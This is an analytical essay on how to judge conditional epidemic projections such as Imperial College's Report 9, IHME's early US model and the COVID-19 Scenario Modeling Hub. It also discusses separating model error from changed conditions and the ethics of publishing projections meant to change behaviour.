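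In an October 2026 blog post, Ben Recht puts the eventual British death toll at around 230,000. This is less than half of the projected 510,000, but it doesn't refute the projection, which assumed no response to the epidemic, because Britain did respond. It doesn't confirm the projection either, since the same toll would be just as compatible with 300,000 or 700,000 deaths had Britain done nothing.

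The suppression figure is fairer to judge because Britain did adopt most of the measures it was based on. The projection did badly, since the toll was about six times the upper end of its range. Ferguson and colleagues also published suppression totals for other scenarios, including a higher R0 and open schools, but the toll exceeded the largest of these, 120,000.

Some of this excess has other explanations. The toll includes deaths after the two simulated years, and later variants spread faster than the original virus, although vaccines reduced deaths. In the simulation with all four measures and an R0 of 2.4, social distancing was also in force at least 71 percent of the time. The suppression figure was therefore a poor guide to what would happen if Britain chose suppression, though it could still be right for a country that kept to the rule.

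### When unmet conditions are a fair defence

Recht (2026), in *Into the Waves*, objects that forecasters can always defend a projection by saying that the government carried out the policy badly. He compares this defense to the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone claims that no Scotsman does a certain thing and, when shown one who does, replies that the man is not a true Scotsman. Recht argues that doctors can't defend a treatment this way, because a treatment works only if patients are willing to take it.

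Medical researchers distinguish between the effect of a drug on people who take it as directed and its effect across everyone who is prescribed it, including those who stop after a week. The suppression scenario estimates something like the first effect, while a minister choosing a policy needs to know the equivalent of the second. Recht is right that a policy people abandon has failed as a policy, but that doesn't show that the simulation was wrong about the effect of keeping it.

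The defence should still have limits. Report 9 allowed for disobedience by assuming that only 70 percent of households would comply with isolation and 50 percent with quarantine. A defender would therefore have to show that compliance was lower than this, not just that some people broke the rules. It is much easier to check whether restrictions were in force when the rule required them. An unmet condition is a reasonable excuse if the modellers stated it beforehand and outsiders can verify that it wasn't met.

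One criticism of the suppression figure compares it with other runs of the same model, so it does not depend on what Britain did or how well it implemented restrictions. Edeling and colleagues reran the Imperial College simulation with different parameter values. According to Recht, the published figure of 20,000 deaths lay at the lower edge of their 68 percent interval, well below the average result. The simulation has more than 900 parameters, and van Basshuysen and colleagues report that three had particularly large effects: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the delay before isolation, and the effectiveness of social distancing.

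Recht adds that the team seems to have chosen parameters to make its preferred policy look better. The rerun is consistent with that, but also with honest optimism about a few poorly known numbers. His complaint that Report 9 did not qualify its figures is only partly fair. The death tolls have no error ranges, but the tables show how they change with R0 and the thresholds, and the text warns of "very large uncertainties" about transmission, policy and voluntary caution. That warning fits poorly with the conclusion that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time", especially as the team had set aside the economic and ethical implications.

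### The wider case against the forecasts

Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, collected failed forecasts from the first months of the pandemic. Projections suggested that New York State might need 140,000 hospital beds and 40,000 intensive-care beds. On 10 April, when the number of intensive-care patients first fell, the state had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital and 4,908 in intensive care.

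New York had restricted contact by then, so this example has the same weakness as the comparison with 510,000. Georgia is a better example. A model from Massachusetts General Hospital projected that even a gradual reopening could lead to more than 23,000 deaths in the state within a month. Georgia reopened, and 896 people died. The state had done roughly what the model assumed, but the projection was still about 26 times too high, perhaps because people stayed careful after the law allowed them to go out.

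Changes in behaviour after a projection can't explain every failure. Ioannidis and colleagues point out that some models could not predict even the next day's deaths. Those deaths result from infections weeks earlier, so these errors must come from the data or the model.

The list also shows the danger of judging too early. It includes a warning by Ashish Jha of Harvard on 10 June 2020 that American deaths would pass 200,000 in September. Ioannidis and colleagues noted that daily deaths had since fallen below the rate Jha assumed. They left a space for the September total, and the count passed 200,000 that month.

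They object that Report 9 assumed too large a benefit, a 25-fold reduction in deaths, from 510,000 to 20,000. The main historical evidence came from 43 American cities in the influenza pandemic of 1918, where restrictions reduced total deaths by perhaps 10 to 20 percent. The gap is serious, but the two figures describe different policies. The cities lifted their restrictions and transmission rebounded, whereas the simulated restrictions kept returning for two years in the hope of a vaccine. Ferguson and colleagues acknowledged that there was no historical example of such a policy.

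The International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) contrasts two critics of epidemic forecasts. Ioannidis regards forecasts as necessary but so far unreliable, while Taleb, who writes about extreme risks, thinks it was a mistake to base decisions on single-number forecasts of an epidemic at all.

Van Basshuysen and colleagues defend Report 9 against the charge that it was too pessimistic. They argue that the report contained a set of projections, and that its publication influenced which of them the real epidemic came to resemble. Steering Britain away from the scenario with 510,000 deaths did not make that scenario inaccurate, so the scenario was not a self-defeating forecast in the strict sense.

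They also identify a weakness in this defence. A rule that lets a household meet one other person allows someone to see a different friend every night or the same friend every time. People's choice between these may depend on how frightening the published projections are. If so, publishing them changes how well the rule works, which can make even the conditional statement false.

### A best case that readers took for a forecast

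People can use the same defence for a projection that was too low. In early April 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) projected about 60,000 American deaths in a first wave ending in May. By the end of May, 107,000 people had died, and journalists had long been calling the model far too optimistic.

*How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (Schroeder 2021) argues that they had misread the projection. The heading on the model's website was "Covid-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020". The model assumed that every state would order people to stay at home, close its schools and non-essential businesses, and severely limit travel. It also assumed that states without these measures would adopt them within seven days, and that all states would keep them until 30 May. Much of the country never had such a lockdown.

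On this reading, 60,000 was a best case, and the message to the public should have been much more pessimistic. Instead, the White House cited the model when it recommended a short extension of far weaker measures, for which the model had no projection.

The institute has to share the blame. Its director, Christopher Murray, answered critics by saying "We were willing to make a forecast", and the institute presented the model on its website as a way for hospitals to prepare for a surge. A hospital buying ventilators needs to know how many patients will come, but a governor deciding whether to close businesses needs projections with and without the closure, because a forecast would depend on a guess about the governor's own decision.

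Schroeder calculates that, if the model was accurate, the failure to impose strict distancing caused about 47,000 deaths by the end of May. We can't tell from the American toll whether the model was accurate. There is some evidence from Germany, which acted aggressively and had about 9,000 deaths in its first wave. That is equivalent to roughly 36,000 in a population the size of America's, so 60,000 was not an absurd figure for a strict lockdown. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and deaths elsewhere declined more slowly than the institute's early bell curve predicted.

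### How much of the gap the projection caused

Report 9 projected 510,000 deaths in Britain if the country did nothing, about 280,000 more than the actual toll. Model error may explain some of that gap. Vaccines, fear of the virus, and restrictions that the government would have imposed anyway explain more of it. Report 9 accounts only for the part due to reactions that would not have happened without it.

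There is some evidence that the Imperial College paper influenced ministers and their advisers. Van Basshuysen and colleagues draw on work by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who traced how SAGE's advice changed in March 2020. On 9 March the committee was still offering a choice of measures. It discussed the paper on 16 March, and two days later it recommended a specific measure, closing schools immediately. Birch suggests that a graph in the paper comparing demand for intensive-care beds with supply may have shown some members the size of the mismatch for the first time.

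But Italy's hospitals were already in crisis, and many countries had introduced similar measures. Britain would probably have followed soon anyway, in which case Report 9 mainly affected when its restrictions began. That could still matter a great deal. If infections double every five days, acting a week earlier cuts the number of infections at the start of restrictions by a factor of 2.6.

The effect on individuals is more speculative, as van Basshuysen and colleagues admit. People in many places reduced their contacts before any order took effect. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used phone records of visits to more than two million businesses to estimate how much of the decline in American economic activity was voluntary. They compared neighbouring areas that had different rules. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, and legal orders accounted for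 only 7 of those points.

If British people behaved similarly, the 510,000 scenario would not have come true even if the government had done nothing. But the orders could still have determined whether cases rose or fell. Suppose R0 is 2.4 and contacts fall in proportion to visits. A voluntary reduction of 53 percent leaves R at 1.13, and cases more than triple in ten periods. Adding the 7 points due to the orders lowers R to 0.96, and cases fall by a third over the same time.

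The study also can't separate fear of the virus from fear of a published projection. Visits fell further in counties with more deaths, which suggests that people were reacting at least partly to the epidemic itself.

An earlier projection raised the same problem. In September 2014, the CDC projected that, without additional interventions or changes in community behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 reported Ebola cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. By that date, the two countries had reported fewer than 20,000. The difference between 550,000 and the reported total is fewer than five doublings, so growth stopping a few months early would be enough to account for it.

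After *Nature* reported that models had overestimated the epidemic, the epidemiologist Caitlin Rivers replied in the same journal that this misunderstood the models' purpose, and that they had helped to inspire the international response. Even if they did, the response didn't necessarily cause the decline. The *New York Times* reported in 2015 that nine of the eleven treatment units built by the American military in Liberia never treated an Ebola patient, because cases had fallen before the units were ready. Safer burials and other changes that Liberians had already made better explain at least the start of the decline.

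### The missing counterfactual

Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, express the difficulty as a sum. Let M be the projected outcome, T the outcome that would really have followed under the assumed conditions, and Y the outcome that people observed under the actual ones. Then

$$M - Y = (M - T) + (T - Y).$$

The first bracket is the model's own error, and the second is the effect of conditions turning out differently. For Report 9's first scenario, M is 510,000 and Y is about 230,000, so the two brackets must add up to about 280,000. Nobody knows T, so the table shows what three possible values would imply.

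| True toll if nobody had responded | Model's error | Effect of the different conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 210,000 too high | 70,000 |
| 510,000 | None | 280,000 |
| 700,000 | 190,000 too low | 470,000 |

A small gap is no more informative. The mitigation figure of 250,000 is close to the real toll, but Britain's restrictions went far beyond mitigation. If mitigation alone would really have led to 400,000 deaths, the model was 150,000 too low, and the stricter policy hid the error by preventing about that many deaths. Howerton and Lessler describe such a model as getting the right answer for the wrong reason. They suggest adding the size of the model's error to the size of the error from assuming the wrong policy, so that the two can't cancel out.

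The missing value of T also explains the preparedness paradox. When people prevent most of the harm from a disaster, the little that remains can make the danger look exaggerated and the precautions unnecessary. Engineers spent years fixing computers for the year 2000, and when little went wrong, some people took this as proof that the engineers had overreacted. The paradox can also weaken later warnings. Van Basshuysen and colleagues raise the possibility that doubts about Report 9's figures contributed to the government's refusal to impose a lockdown in autumn 2020.

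The opposite mistake is to credit precautions with the whole gap between the projection and the outcome. Ioannidis and colleagues called it "the worst nightmare" that scientists might attribute every failed prediction to the success of lockdowns. In both mistakes, the person judging the projection chooses a value for T because it is convenient.

Howerton and Lessler describe three ways to estimate the model's error. First, researchers can score only the scenarios that came close to reality. Second, they can rerun the model with the conditions that occurred, measure its errors in many places, and work out how the error changes with the conditions. Rerunning requires modellers to ignore everything they have learned since, and they have an incentive not to. Third, researchers can use places where the conditions differed to estimate T itself, for example by relating vaccination rates to hospital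 admissions across American states. Howerton and Lessler prefer this third method when a good statistical model is available.

*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) includes a rerun of this kind. The researchers gave their model the policies that a government adopted, but no hospital admissions from after the starting date. The model underestimated total admissions over four weeks by 9.7 percent when started just before a second national lockdown. This is a good result, but a language model may have learned from its training data how the pandemic went. The researchers also acknowledge that success under the real policy does not show that projections for other policies are correct.

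Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* that a model used to forecast the effects of a new intervention has to assume how the intervention would change transmission, behaviour and even the reporting of cases. Past data may contain little information about any of these changes.

### Scoring projections whose assumptions held

The largest practical test so far uses the simplest of the three methods. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) assessed the 14 rounds of projections that the hub published between February 2021 and November 2022. The hub began work in December 2020 as a companion to the Forecast Hub.

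In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for 12 to 52 weeks ahead. Nearly every round had four scenarios, which combined two assumptions about one uncertain factor with two about another. A round might combine high and low vaccination with a more and a less transmissible variant. The organisers wanted the true value to fall between the two assumptions in each pair, and it did in 14 of the 19 pairs that could later be checked.

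Howerton and colleagues then chose which projections were fair to score. They discarded all weeks after an unanticipated variant became dominant, which removed 79 of 400 weeks. Such variants arrived after 22 weeks on average. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenarios closest to the real vaccination rates and variants. This left only 31 percent of all combinations of scenario and week.

The table shows how the Hub's combined projection performed in those weeks. In the last two rows, a value below 1 means the projection beat the alternative.

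| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the combined 95% intervals | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Coverage of a typical single model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Score relative to assuming no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Score relative to four-week forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

Single models were badly overconfident even when their assumptions roughly held, so wrong assumptions cannot fully explain why projections failed. Combining the models helped a great deal. The combination unsurprisingly did worse than the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, which used much more recent data.

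The combined projection still often missed turning points, identifying only 24 percent of the periods in which cases, admissions or deaths were rising. It performed worst during the Delta wave in 2021, even though Delta's transmissibility fell within the range the scenarios had assumed. Howerton and colleagues list fast-waning vaccine protection and a change in people's behaviour during the early-summer lull among the likely causes. The Hub's projections were much better for the first Omicron wave, when behaviour was relatively stable.

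If the method selected the right scenarios, they should have scored better than the rejected ones, but they did so in only 57 percent of comparisons. Choosing scenarios after the event also favours the projections, because forecasters get no chance to submit several versions. Howerton and Lessler, who both worked on the evaluation, now recommend this method only when the other two are impossible.

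It also leaves out the assumptions that matter most for Report 9. Several early rounds included scenarios about restrictions, but Howerton and colleagues lacked the data to check which scenario had come closest to reality. A similar test of Report 9 would need a record of the restrictions in force and how well people followed them. It could then score the suppression projections for spring 2020, up to the point where the government departed from the rule.

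### Judging models by their effects

Van Basshuysen and colleagues think people should judge epidemic models by their effects as well as their accuracy. They compare a modeller to a doctor who tells a patient he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years unless he changes his habits. If the patient changes them and lives, nobody calls the doctor incompetent for not knowing when the patient would otherwise have died. But they allow this kind of judgement only afterwards. They say modellers should not design, choose or publish a model for the sake of its effects, which they call "wishful modelling".

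*Performative paternalism* (Ortmann, 2025) contrasts this view with that of the philosophers Winsberg and Harvard, who hold that changing behaviour is never a legitimate purpose for a model. Restrictions cause harm, and reasonable people disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed it. Winsberg and Harvard think that modellers who publish an unlikely worst case to make people act are settling that question when they should be informing the debate. Ioannidis and colleagues give examples of such harm, including heart patients who avoided hospitals and cancer patients who were treated too late. But they concede that a false prophecy of doom may do some good if all it does is persuade people to wash their hands.

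Suppose modellers expect 20,000 deaths but announce 100,000 so that people will stay at home. Ortmann identifies four wrongs in this: the modellers disguise persuasion as prediction, make a decision that belongs to politicians, misdescribe the epidemic, and may impose an outcome that part of the public would have rejected.

Ortmann doubts, however, that modellers can keep out of such decisions by considering effects only afterwards. The doctor in the analogy gives the warning in order to change the patient's habits, so the analogy contradicts the rule it is meant to support. Modellers who expect the public to react can't pretend otherwise. Building the reaction into the model doesn't help, because someone still has to decide whether to do so and what to publish. In the earlier example, publishing the self-consistent forecast halved the peak, and the health ministry would have affected the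 outcome whatever its motives.

Ortmann therefore defends some deliberate influence. It is unobjectionable when it is open and authorised, as with the doctor, or with economists whom a government hires to design an auction. Hidden influence needs much stronger reasons. Ortmann's example is a pessimistic model of climate negotiations, which may become true by discouraging countries from cooperating. If the model is already doing harm and the evidence does not favour it over more hopeful ones, researchers may prefer another model partly because of its effects.

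This argument does not justify inflating a death toll. The researchers in the climate example choose between models that the evidence supports equally well, whereas the modellers who announce 100,000 deaths actually expect a different number. Ortmann also distinguishes the climate case from COVID-19, where no harmful model was already in place.

Record and Pershing's simulation favoured exaggeration only because false alarms carried no penalty. In practice, an exaggerated projection is hard to expose. If restrictions follow, an honest projection and an inflated one may both end up far above the real toll, and Ortmann warns that a bad model could escape refutation this way. Outsiders can detect the exaggeration only if they can rerun the model with the measures actually taken. They could not do this for Report 9 until Britain was already in lockdown, because the team did not release its code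 for more than a month.
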